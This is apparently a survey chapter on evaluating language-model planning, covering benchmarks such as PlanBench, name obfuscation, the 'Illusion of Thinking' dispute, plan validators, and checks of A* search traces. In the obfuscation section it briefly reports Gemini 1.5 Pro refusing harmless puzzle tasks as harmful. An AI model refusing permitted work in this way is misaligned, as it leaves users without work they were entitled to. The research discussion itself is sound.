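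One remedy is to train on small instances and test on larger ones, but the number of objects can be a misleading measure of size. Katz and colleagues give the example of a test set with 7 to 20 blocks in which no plan may exceed ten actions. Since each move takes two actions, no test problem involves moving more than five blocks, which is no more than the training problems required. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a real data set with a similar limit. The researchers generated Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 12 blocks and plans of up to 39 actions, but kept only those that need at most 16 actions. In a 12-block task, at least four blocks therefore never move. The training and test sets also have the same distribution of plan lengths. The test set can measure performance on similar problems, but it can't support a claim about larger ones.

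The same researchers solved their instances with a classical planner before using them, a common practice that keeps unsolvable tasks out of the test set. However, a model that returns a plan for every task is then never penalized for failing to detect that no plan exists. If the planner has a time limit, the filter may also remove the solvable instances that need the most search.

Filtering test problems by the results of the systems under test is worse. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) leaves out Floortile, a domain in which robots paint a pattern on floor tiles, because no existing method achieved more than trivial accuracy on it. Gemini 3 Pro has since solved 26 of the 45 new Floortile tasks from Corrêa and colleagues, more than any of the three classical planners in their comparison. A benchmark without Floortile would not have shown the earlier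 failure or the later progress.

Translating PDDL into English can also introduce errors. In an early version of the AutoPlanBench benchmark, the action "get-pop", which meant fetching a soda, became "get population of an object". A model that fails such a task may have planned correctly for the task as the English described it.

### Obfuscation

Names such as "stack" and "clear" give a model hints that the formal rules do not contain. To remove these hints, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for planning with language models, includes versions of each domain that replace the names of actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. In an example from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), "stack" becomes "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" and "clear" becomes "tv30k33pzoulq16w". Renaming does not affect a classical planner, because it does not use the meanings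 of the names.

Obfuscating the names in a planning domain controls for the help a model gets from them, but not for its familiarity with the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never recognised the other four domains, but still solved nearly as many tasks in them as it did without obfuscation.

Obfuscating the names in a problem also adds difficulties unrelated to search. A model has to keep track of meaningless strings, which takes more text. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to solve an obfuscated Blocksworld task, far more than with the usual names. A model may therefore fail because it runs out of tokens. Misleading words can also create real ambiguity, which is why Katz and colleagues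 doubt that such domains are a reliable test of language models. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, report that Gemini 1.5 Pro could not be tested on obfuscated Blocksworld tasks because it refused to answer them, on the grounds that a response would be harmful.

An obfuscated benchmark can enter training data once it is published. To check for this, the same researchers generated new random names, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 52.8 to 37.3 per cent. But they also changed the prompt format, so the drop could have come from either change. A success on an obfuscated task is easier to interpret than a failure, which has many possible causes.

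### PlanBench, an outgrown benchmark

PlanBench's main test set contains 600 Blocksworld instances, which have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 actions. A smaller set of 285 instances covers Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. These problems were hard for the language models of the time, and GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent of the Blocksworld instances.

In 2024, o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of a set of 600 Blocksworld instances, but these were too small to reveal its weakness on larger problems. When Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave it 110 harder instances, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, its score fell to 23.6 per cent.

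The obfuscated sets remained difficult for longer, but La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini-3-flash solved 97 per cent of obfuscated Blocksworld tasks without outside tools. It scored between 96.8 and 99.2 per cent on three other PlanBench sets. GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3 per cent on obfuscated Blocksworld and between 7.3 and 49.3 per cent on the other three.

This gap is more likely to come from the test set-up than from PlanBench's ability to separate leading models. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6 per cent on the same four sets, against about 28 per cent for GPT-5.4, so the newer model may have run with settings that allowed it little reasoning. Each run covered only 50 problems per set, and a language model judged the answers. Repeated judgements of the same GPT-5.4 answers differed by up to 10 percentage points, so small differences are meaningless, but this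 variation cannot explain a gap of this size.

*PlanBench* leaves almost no room to measure improvement among the best models, one of which already scores 97 per cent. AIMS's *PlanBench* page, from a Stanford laboratory, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated based on results for 42 systems, which may be true of those systems taken together. Researchers still use it; *ARBOR* (2026), for example, reproduces its original Blocksworld prompt. The newer test set of Corrêa and colleagues leaves more room for improvement, with Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 actions, but a larger Blocksworld still doesn't require search.

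### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. They ran 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper concludes that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the results mainly reflected faults in the tests.

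The clearest fault was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The Apple researchers used a boat for three people and included instances with six or more pairs, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) states that a solution exists if and only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1, so the limit for k = 3 is five pairs.

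Breadth-first search would have caught the mistake. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, so the puzzle has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 states. The search can explore every reachable state almost instantly and prove that no plan exists. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a later study of the same four puzzles, does use breadth-first search to verify solution lengths.

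Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable instances only, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. A simple rule solves these instances without search. One pair stays in the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time, so every actor is always with the right agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings are safe.

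Impossible instances don't explain all the failures in the original experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution and at most 128 states. Shojaee and colleagues have since revised their paper to use at most five pairs.

Lawsen's other main criticism concerns the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move in at most 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten. The last column below uses Lawsen's formula for the probability of an answer without errors, pᵀ, where p is the accuracy per token and T is the number of tokens.

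| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no error if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

The limit rules out a complete answer for 13 or more disks, and the revised paper drops all puzzles with more than 12. But most models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list of moves needs only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

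Early stopping cannot explain every failure, because many answers contained illegal moves long before the token limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around move 100 with ten disks, and before move 50 with twelve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers with a budget of 30,000 tokens and concludes that the token limit was not the main constraint.

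Another possible explanation, illustrated in the last column of the table, is that the model has a small, constant error rate. Such a model would succeed on most five-disk puzzles and fail on most eight-disk puzzles, without any change in how it reasons. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. It doesn't explain why Claude's first error came earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

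The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because a short recursive rule determines every move. When Shojaee and colleagues put this rule in the prompt, the models failed at roughly the same size as before, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the moves. Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. But writing a well-known program is a different ability from executing thousands of moves, which is all the original test measured.

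The block-stacking puzzle also had a mismatch between its prompt, which required a shortest solution, and its simulator, which accepted any valid one. As Lawsen points out, a model that followed the instructions would have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was scored on.

Lawsen's criticism is decisive for River Crossing with six or more pairs, but it only partly explains the Hanoi results. For a user who needs a correct plan, an answer with an illegal move is a failure even if the model understands the rule. These specific limits have since changed, however. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-action plan in Miconic, a lift-scheduling domain.

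### Clean benchmarks or harder ones

Katz and colleagues discuss the argument that evaluators should stop trying to protect fixed test sets, because developers train models on so much public text that nobody can guarantee a model has never seen a particular benchmark, or even its solutions. According to this argument, evaluators should instead use harder tests in which memory helps little, such as new instances, unfamiliar kinds of problem and interactive tasks that resemble real use.

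In their reply, Katz and colleagues accept that tests must withstand contamination and recommend new instances themselves. They object that harder benchmarks often lack an exact definition of a correct answer, so evaluators must rely on the opinion of a person or another model. Harder benchmarks also tend to combine reading, planning, tool use and formatting in one score, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong.

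The trip-planning part of Natural Plan illustrates both problems. Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4 per cent on it and GPT-5.4 only 5.3 per cent. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the tasks and found that the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 does the same, its low score reflects a different reading of one rule and is weak evidence about its ability to plan.

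New instances with a precise definition of success avoid these problems, but they are not enough if the domain is old. A generator can produce a million Blocksworld tasks that no model has seen, and the same rule will solve all of them. Writing new domains, as the competition does, protects better but takes more work, because someone has to write the domain and the generator and check that no simple rule solves the instances. Once the domain is public, developers may include it in the next model's training data.

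## Checking plans with an independent validator

A validator tests soundness by executing each plan and accepting it only if it is correct. This takes polynomial time, so plans of a thousand actions are easy to check. Checking that a plan is optimal is much harder because it requires proving that no better plan exists, a problem Katz and colleagues describe as PSPACE-complete.

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe *VAL*, the standard validator for PDDL. They built it to check several thousand plans for the third International Planning Competition. Patrik Haslum wrote a second validator, *INVAL*, which is simpler and slower. A user can be more confident in a result when both validators agree on it. If they disagree, either one of them has a bug or the definition of PDDL is ambiguous.

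### What a validator does

1. It parses the domain, the instance and the plan. Each line of the plan must name an action from the domain and give it the right number and types of objects.
2. It sets the current state to the start state. Any fact that the instance does not list is false.
3. It takes the next action, substitutes the objects for the variables in the action's definition, and checks that every precondition holds in the current state. If one does not, it rejects the plan.
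4. It removes the facts that the action deletes, adds the facts that the action adds, and returns to step 3.
5. After the last action, it accepts the plan if the goal holds and rejects it otherwise.

In the three-by-three maze, the walker starts at (0,2) and has to reach (1,0). The cell (0,2) is written c02, so the first action of a correct plan is (move c02 c01). Its preconditions are (at c02), (adjacent c02 c01) and (free c01). All three hold, so the validator deletes (at c02) and adds (at c01). The table traces this plan and two faulty ones to the end.

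| Plan | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) | now at (0,1) | now at (0,0) | now at (1,0) | accepted |
| Diagonal: (0,2), (0,1), (1,0) | now at (0,1) | (adjacent c01 c10) is false | – | rejected at action 2 |
| Short: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) | now at (0,1) | now at (0,0) | – | rejected because (at c10) is false |

VAL can also report which conditions would have to change to repair a plan, but the user has to find the repair. Under its rules, the advice for the diagonal plan is to make (adjacent c01 c10) true, which no action can do.

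Validators can be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could accept an invalid plan because it confused facts that are the same string without spaces. For example, it treated (P O AOB) as satisfying the precondition (P OA OB). Typical generated names such as b1 and b12 cannot collide in this way, and the bug never appeared on competition tasks. VAL also crashed on 111 competition instances, and INVAL could run forever on a domain with circular types.

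Abdulaziz and Lammich reported these bugs and wrote their own validator, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a plan if and only if the task is well-formed and the plan is valid. The proof does not cover the parser, and it depends on a definition of "valid" that people still have to read and agree with. But this definition is only 50 lines long, compared with 224 lines of code for the same part of VAL. The validator is about as fast as VAL.

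Some researchers write their own checker. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks syntax, preconditions and the goal. Running such a checker and VAL on the same plans is an easy way to find mistakes in either.

A validator checks a plan only against the PDDL description, so when a task is given in English, the English must match the PDDL. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 translate 50 PDDL tasks into English, checked the translations by hand, and used the hidden PDDL to judge the answers.

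They also validated each action as an agent took it, and ended the run at the first illegal action. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks by writing a complete plan, but no agent solved more than 40 per cent by acting. An agent with enough calls could read the task, write the same complete plan and then execute it, so acting cannot be the harder test. The agents did worse because they mostly acted without inspecting the current state, and illegal actions ended most of their failed runs.

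### Soundness rate and coverage

Suppose a test contains 100 solvable tasks. A model returns plans for 60 of them, and the validator accepts 45.

- Soundness rate: valid plans among those returned, 45/60 = 75 per cent.
- Coverage: valid plans among all tasks, 45/100 = 45 per cent.

Another model might return a plan for every task and also get 45 right. Its coverage would be the same, but 55 per cent of its plans would be wrong, compared with 25 per cent for the cautious model. This difference matters to anyone who acts on the plans without checking them. A model that answers a single task correctly and declines the rest has a perfect soundness rate but is almost useless. If the test also includes unsolvable tasks, any plan for one of them is invalid and lowers the soundness rate, but doesn't affect coverage, which counts only solvable tasks.

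Many papers report only one of these figures. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL and discarded the invalid ones, so the combination of model and validator was sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 tasks. The model's own soundness rate could be anything from 68 per cent, if it returned a plan for every task, to 100 per cent, if it returned no plan for the other 115.

The percentage of valid plans depends on whether cases without a readable plan are counted. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), whose experiments now include models from 2026, asked language models for 16,000 plans and discarded 5,479 cases in which the model ran out of time or produced no readable plan. Two other figures in the paper imply that about a third of the remaining 10,521 plans were valid, or about 22 per cent of the original 16,000. Discarding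 failures can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that times out on the hardest tasks is scored only on the easier ones.

### Partial scores for invalid plans

Armony and colleagues argue that a verdict of valid or invalid tells researchers too little about how a model fails. They therefore add several finer measures:

- **Last executable action** is the share of a plan's actions that come before the first illegal one. It is 1/2 for the diagonal plan and 1 for the short plan.
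- **Executability rate** is the share of plans with no illegal action, whether or not they reach the goal.
- **Steps to validity** is the number of edits that turn a plan into a similar correct one. The short plan needs one edit (add the last move) and the diagonal plan two (change a move and add another). The correct plan for comparison is the most similar of five low-cost plans, so an invalid plan may be closer to some other valid plan than the number suggests.

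In Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space, three models had the same share of valid plans but failed in very different ways.

| Model | Valid | All actions legal, goal not reached | Illegal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 15% | 46% |

A model can have a high executability rate and still rarely reach the goal. A plan that only steps back and forth between two cells of the maze contains no illegal action, but it never reaches the exit. In Satellite, a prompt that asked models to keep track of the state led to plans that were 96 per cent executable but only 17 per cent valid, while a prompt in PDDL led to plans that were 65 per cent executable and 57 per cent valid. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) uses the word "sound" for plans that are merely executable. By that definition, 97 per cent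 of GPT 6 Sol's plans in Satellite would count as sound.

Across all domains, 58.3 per cent of the invalid plans failed at the first action. Armony and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that language models track the state as they write a plan. That may be true of many of the models, but the 58.3 per cent figure includes plans from small open models such as Qwen3 8B. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with GPT 6 Sol's results in Satellite, where nearly every plan was legal from start to finish.

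### Language models as judges, and checkers inside the solver

A language model can also judge plans, but it predicts the effects of each action, whereas a validator computes them. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) compared a model's verdicts on 100 Blocksworld plans with those of the validator VAL.

| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
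| 55 valid plans | 54 | 1 |
| 45 invalid plans | 38 | 7 |

Of the 92 plans that the model accepted, 59 per cent were valid, hardly more than the 55 per cent before any checking. The model judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly, compared with 55 if it had accepted them all.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers can also do harm. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), models that criticised and revised their own answers often did worse than models that gave their first guess. Performance improved when a sound verifier checked the answers instead. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) suggests that earlier researchers were more optimistic about self-criticism because many had studied tasks such as essay writing, where no exact verifier can show when a model misjudges its own answer.

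These experiments used older models, and current ones may well be better judges. But an evaluator needs a validator or careful human checking to find out how often a judge accepts invalid plans, and there is little reason to use the judge if a validator exists. A judge is more useful for tasks without a formal description, provided the evaluator measures its error rate on a sample.

Katz and colleagues warn that a checker built into the solver's own code may not test whether each action is one of the allowed actions, and they cite the code of Tree of Thoughts as an example. In the maze, a checker that looks only at the last cell would accept the diagonal plan. A checker can also share a bug with the solver. If it reused the faulty Blocksworld code from AutoToS, it would accept plans in which the robot picks up a block while already holding another.

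### Generating plans until one is valid

A validator can also be part of the planner. The system samples a plan from the model, returns it if the validator accepts it, and otherwise tries again. The system is sound even if the model is unreliable, because it returns only plans that the validator has accepted. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* reports good results from this method even when the model gets no feedback about its errors.

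If sampled plans are independent and each is valid with probability p (the acceptance rate), the system needs 1/p samples on average to find a valid one. For a plan of n steps, each correct with probability q, Lawsen's formula for independent errors gives p = qⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Average samples, 100 steps | Average samples, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 2.7 | 7.5 |
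| 95% | 169 | about 28,500 |
| 90% | about 37,600 | about 1.4 billion |

Doubling the length of the plan squares the number of samples required, so a method that needs few samples on short plans can be useless on longer ones.

Acceptance rates also vary between tasks. An average of 50 per cent could mean that every task needs about two samples, or that the model always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, in which case more sampling would not raise coverage. A score that counts a task as solved if any of 64 samples is correct therefore measures the model together with a validator and a sampling budget.

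The wrapper does not make the system complete. On an unsolvable task, it rejects plans forever without establishing that no valid plan exists. On a solvable task, if each sample has the same positive probability p of being valid, the chance of having no valid plan after k samples is (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to 0. This property, the probabilistic completeness of random search, has little practical value if p is tiny.

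Replacing the validator with an imperfect judge does the most damage when valid plans are rare. Suppose each step of a 100-step plan has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, so that about 0.6 per cent of sampled plans are valid. In 10,000 samples, a judge that accepts every valid plan and only 1 per cent of invalid ones would accept about 59 valid plans and 99 invalid ones, so nearly two thirds of the plans the system returned would be invalid.

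### Utility or guarantees

Katz and colleagues present the case for judging planners by how useful they are. Practical systems often combine an unreliable method with a validator and work well, so on this view it is too rigid to require the same formal guarantees of every method in a comparison. Researchers should compare coverage, plan quality and robustness on equal budgets, and report failure rates and costs.

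They reply that valid plans can be extremely rare among the candidates, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length, so the wrapper may need an impractical number of samples. A high acceptance rate may also occur because the test tasks resemble the training data. They therefore ask researchers to report acceptance rates and sampling budgets.

The strength of this reply depends on the domain. On the new tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, leading models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 actions. A model that gets each action right about 99.65 per cent of the time has an even chance of getting 200 actions right, so the wrapper would need only two samples on average. In Sokoban, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on two thirds of the tasks. More sampling might solve many of these or none, and we cannot tell which from a single coverage figure. The utility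 argument is convincing where researchers have measured the acceptance rate for each task and counted the computation used on every rejected sample.

### Can transformers learn to verify plans?

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, ask whether a transformer trained to check short plans can also check longer ones. Any finite training set has a longest plan, so a transformer that cannot check longer plans than those it was trained on has not learnt to verify plans in general.

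Their analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Earlier work proved that, under an idealised model of training, transformers can learn a task from short inputs and generalise to longer ones if such a program exists for the task. On tasks that provably have no such program, transformers have tended to fail on longer inputs. Sarrof and colleagues extend the language so that programs can also check whether two positions refer to the same object. This lets the analysis cover plans that are longer and involve more objects than those in training.

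Whether counting is enough depends on what the actions do.

- In a **delete-free** domain, actions only add facts. A fact is true if it held at the start or if at least one action has added it.
- In a **well-formed** domain, every listed effect changes the state whenever the action applies. No action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Start with 1 if the fact held initially and 0 if not, add the number of actions that added it, and subtract the number that deleted it. The result is 1 if the fact is true now and 0 if it is false.
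- In general **STRIPS** domains, the basic kind that PDDL can express, an effect may change nothing, and counting can fail. If a plan adds red to a bag twice and then removes it, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red. The verifier has to find the last action that affected the fact.
- With **conditional effects**, what an action does depends on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the verifier has to know whether the number of presses is odd or even. C-RASP cannot express this.

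The maze is well-formed. In the short plan, the walker enters (0,1) once and leaves it once, so the count for (at c01) is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which means the walker is no longer there.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to verify plans of any length in all delete-free and well-formed domains. For the other two classes, they prove only that some domains have no suitable program. The first two classes cover much of what researchers use. For 70 per cent of the domains in the 2023 competition's learning track, the problem generators produce only well-formed instances.

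To test the theory, they trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Each input contained the start state, the plan and the goal, and the network had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

| Domain | Well-formed version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Grippers, a robot carrying balls | high accuracy on longer plans | delete-free: high, with a slight decline |
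| Colors, balls added to and removed from bags | high accuracy on longer plans | STRIPS: declines with length |
| Lights Out, five by five lights | perfect generalisation | conditional effects: no better than chance |

The two versions of Lights Out describe the same puzzle. The well-formed version replaces the 25 buttons with 512 actions, one for each on/off combination of the lights that each button affects. Each action's name shows which of those lights were on, so the network no longer has to work this out from the earlier presses. An evaluator who tests a model as a verifier should therefore report exactly how the domain is written.

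The positive theorem assumes a training procedure that always selects the simplest network consistent with the data, and it does not specify what length of training plan is enough. The negative results apply to networks that answer immediately, so a language model might still be able to verify such plans by writing out the state after every action, as a validator does. Núñez-Molina and colleagues had already shown that a restricted kind of transformer can represent a verifier for STRIPS plans, so the obstacle Sarrof and colleagues found lies in learning one from short examples.

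## Checking the written record of the search

A validator can confirm that a plan is correct, but it can't show how the model found the plan. Some models write a trace of their search before the plan. If the trace is meant to follow a known algorithm, a program can check every step. Models sometimes write a faulty trace and then a correct plan, so an evaluator has to decide how to interpret a faulty trace.

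### From a search to training text

Two papers from 2024 set the pattern for this kind of training. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained models on complete searches, including the wrong turns and the backtracking. Lehnert and colleagues trained theirs on traces of A\*. For the three-by-three maze, the model learns to write this:

```
create 0 2 c0 c3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
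close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
close  1 0 c3 c0
plan 0 2
plan 0 1
plan 0 0
plan 1 0
```

Each line of the trace has five tokens, and the letter c marks the two costs, g and h. The model is trained on the description of a maze followed by this text, and learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it.

In one of the two versions of the training data that Lehnert and colleagues made, A\* breaks ties by a fixed rule, so each maze has exactly one correct output and an evaluator can compare it with the model's output token by token. On more than 90 per cent of unseen mazes, the models reproduced outputs thousands of tokens long without an error. This comparison is stricter than checking whether a trace follows the rules of A\*, because it also rejects traces that break a tie differently.

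In the other version, A\* breaks ties at random, so many different traces are correct. Here the researchers sampled 64 outputs per maze and counted a success if any of them contained an optimal plan, regardless of the trace before it. These scores therefore don't measure whether the traces were correct.

Models trained on traces also needed less data. With few training mazes, a trace-trained model of 15 million parameters did much better than a model of 175 million trained on plans alone. Lehnert and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation a model can do while it writes the trace. On their account, the model reaches the plan by imitating the search.

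### Replaying a trace

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested that account with a validator for A\* traces. The validator carries out each operation in a trace, line by line, on its own open and closed lists. A "create" line must name a free cell next to the most recently closed cell, and a "close" line must name a cell on the open list. By the end, the goal must be closed and the plan must agree with the trace.

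The validator distinguishes seven types of error. Each of the following changes to the maze example would trigger one of them.

| Change | First error |
|---|---|
| "close 0 1 c1 c2" loses its last token | parsing error |
| "create 1 2 c1 c2" follows the first close line | wall exploration: (1,2) is a wall |
| "create 1 0 c2 c0" follows the second close line | invalid neighbour: (1,0) is diagonal to (0,1) |
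| "close 0 1 c1 c2" appears twice | already closed |
| "create 1 0 c3 c0" is missing | not in the open list, when the trace closes (1,0) |
| "close 1 0 c3 c0" is missing | goal not reached |
| the plan goes through (1,1) instead of (0,0) | mismatch between trace and plan |

The program reports only the first error, because one illegal step can make many later steps illegal. In the last row, the plan is correct and as short as possible, so a plan validator would accept it. However, the trace reached the goal through (0,0) and never expanded (1,1).

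### A legal search that is not A\*

An early version of *Beyond Semantics* listed a further error, which was to close a cell while another open cell has a lower f. The revised version, with the seven types above, leaves this out. Its counts for the seven errors and "no error" add up to exactly 100 per cent. Unless the program applies the rule and files violations under another heading, it would accept the following trace, shown from the point where (0,1) has just been closed:

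```
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  1 1 c2 c1
create 2 1 c3 c2
create 1 0 c3 c0
close  2 1 c3 c2
close  1 0 c3 c0
```

The trace closes (2,1), which has f = 3 + 2 = 5, while the goal and (0,0) are both still open with f = 3. A\* would never do this, but every line is a legal operation on the two lists. The seven checks can therefore confirm that a trace is a graph search, but not that it is A\*. On a map where the order matters, such a search can return a suboptimal plan.

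Two other faults seem to escape the listed checks. A trace can leave out a successor. If "create 1 1 c2 c1" is missing from the original trace, everything after it still replays correctly. Like pruning, this can make a search incomplete. A trace can also give the wrong g or h, values that none of the seven descriptions mentions. An evaluator can catch all three faults by recomputing the costs, working out which create lines A\* would have written after each expansion, and requiring each closed node to have the lowest f at that point, with ties allowed.

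### Correct plans with invalid traces

For their experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues took the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open language model, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They started from random weights, so the model knew nothing except what the mazes taught it. The first training set contained 50,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells with their A\* traces. The test sets contained 1,000 mazes from each of five generators:

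- Wilson's algorithm, which also produced the training mazes.
- Kruskal's algorithm.
- Depth-first search (DFS), used here to carve passages.
- Drunkard's walk, which clears cells along a random walk and so leaves open areas.
- The method of Lehnert and colleagues, which turns 30 to 50 per cent of the cells into walls at random.

In their standard form, the first three algorithms produce mazes without loops, in which exactly one route connects any two cells. Training on Wilson mazes therefore rarely includes a choice between two routes to the same place, though such choices are common in the other two kinds of maze.

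The table shows the results for three models trained on Wilson mazes. One learnt from plans alone, one from correct traces, and one from swapped traces, which the researchers made by pairing each maze with another maze's trace.

| Test mazes | Plans only: correct plans | Correct traces: correct plans | Valid traces among those plans | Swapped traces: correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 35.1% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
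| Kruskal | 35.0% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| DFS | 21.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Lehnert and colleagues' method | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |

On familiar mazes, the model trained on correct traces nearly always wrote a valid trace when its plan was correct. About 24 of its 501 correct plans had invalid traces, compared with about 55 of 308 on DFS mazes. On Drunkard mazes, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell to 4.0 per cent, but that is one plan out of only 25.

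Validity can be higher on unfamiliar types of maze. A later model was trained on 500,000 mazes of the type used by Lehnert and colleagues. On new mazes of that type, 81.1 per cent of its correct plans had valid traces, compared with 89.0 per cent on Wilson mazes and 93.0 per cent on Kruskal mazes, neither of which were in its training data. Validity evidently depends on the type of maze as well as on its familiarity.

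When the researchers repeated this run from a different random start, the validity figure for Wilson mazes fell from 89.0 to 42.6 per cent, although plan accuracy rose slightly to 43.3 per cent. This looks like a reporting error. On all five test sets, the second run's validity figure is just below its plan accuracy, as it would be if it gave the share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace. If so, between 91 and 98 per cent of the correct plans had valid traces, and the two runs roughly agree.

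Valmeekam and colleagues also audited the original models of Lehnert and colleagues, which range from 15 to 175 million parameters, using 6,400 responses in each of five runs. At every size, a significant number of correct plans followed invalid traces. They also found incorrect traces in just under one per cent of the original training data, so they wrote their own A\* program for the new experiments. The audit is compatible with the high exact-match scores because those scores apply only to models trained with fixed tie-breaking and still allow errors in up to a tenth of the outputs.

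### One error in a thousand steps

A single error makes a trace of any length invalid. Lawsen's formula, which assumes that errors are independent, gives a trace of 1,000 operations (5,000 tokens) a probability q¹⁰⁰⁰ of being valid, where q is the accuracy per operation.

| Valid traces | Correct operations |
|---|---|
| 95.2% | 99.995% |
| 82.1% | 99.98% |
| 4.0% | 99.68% |

A model that produces hardly any valid traces may therefore still carry out nearly every step correctly. The low share of valid traces is what matters to someone who needs a guarantee, because a single illegal step breaks the proof of soundness. But it is a misleading measure of whether the model has learnt anything like A\* unless the position and type of the first error are also given.

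The counts of first errors support this caution. A model trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes made no error in 42.6 per cent of its responses across the five test sets. The most common first error, in 35.8 per cent of responses, was text that did not parse. In another 10.2 per cent the model closed a cell that was not on the open list, in 8.2 per cent the trace was legal but the plan did not match it, and in 3.0 per cent the model entered a wall. More than half of the invalid traces therefore failed first on their format, which may or may not reflect a mistake in the search.

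### Training on the wrong traces

The model trained on swapped traces never writes a valid trace. Its traces are for some other maze, so they start from the wrong cell and pass through walls. It still gives a correct plan as often as the model trained on correct traces, and ten times as often on Drunkard mazes.

This is the strongest evidence in *Beyond Semantics* against the idea that a model benefits from traces because it learns to execute A\*, but its strength depends on the training run. The next table compares correct and swapped traces on new mazes from the same generator as the training mazes.

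| Training run | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Wilson mazes | 50.1% | 51.6% |
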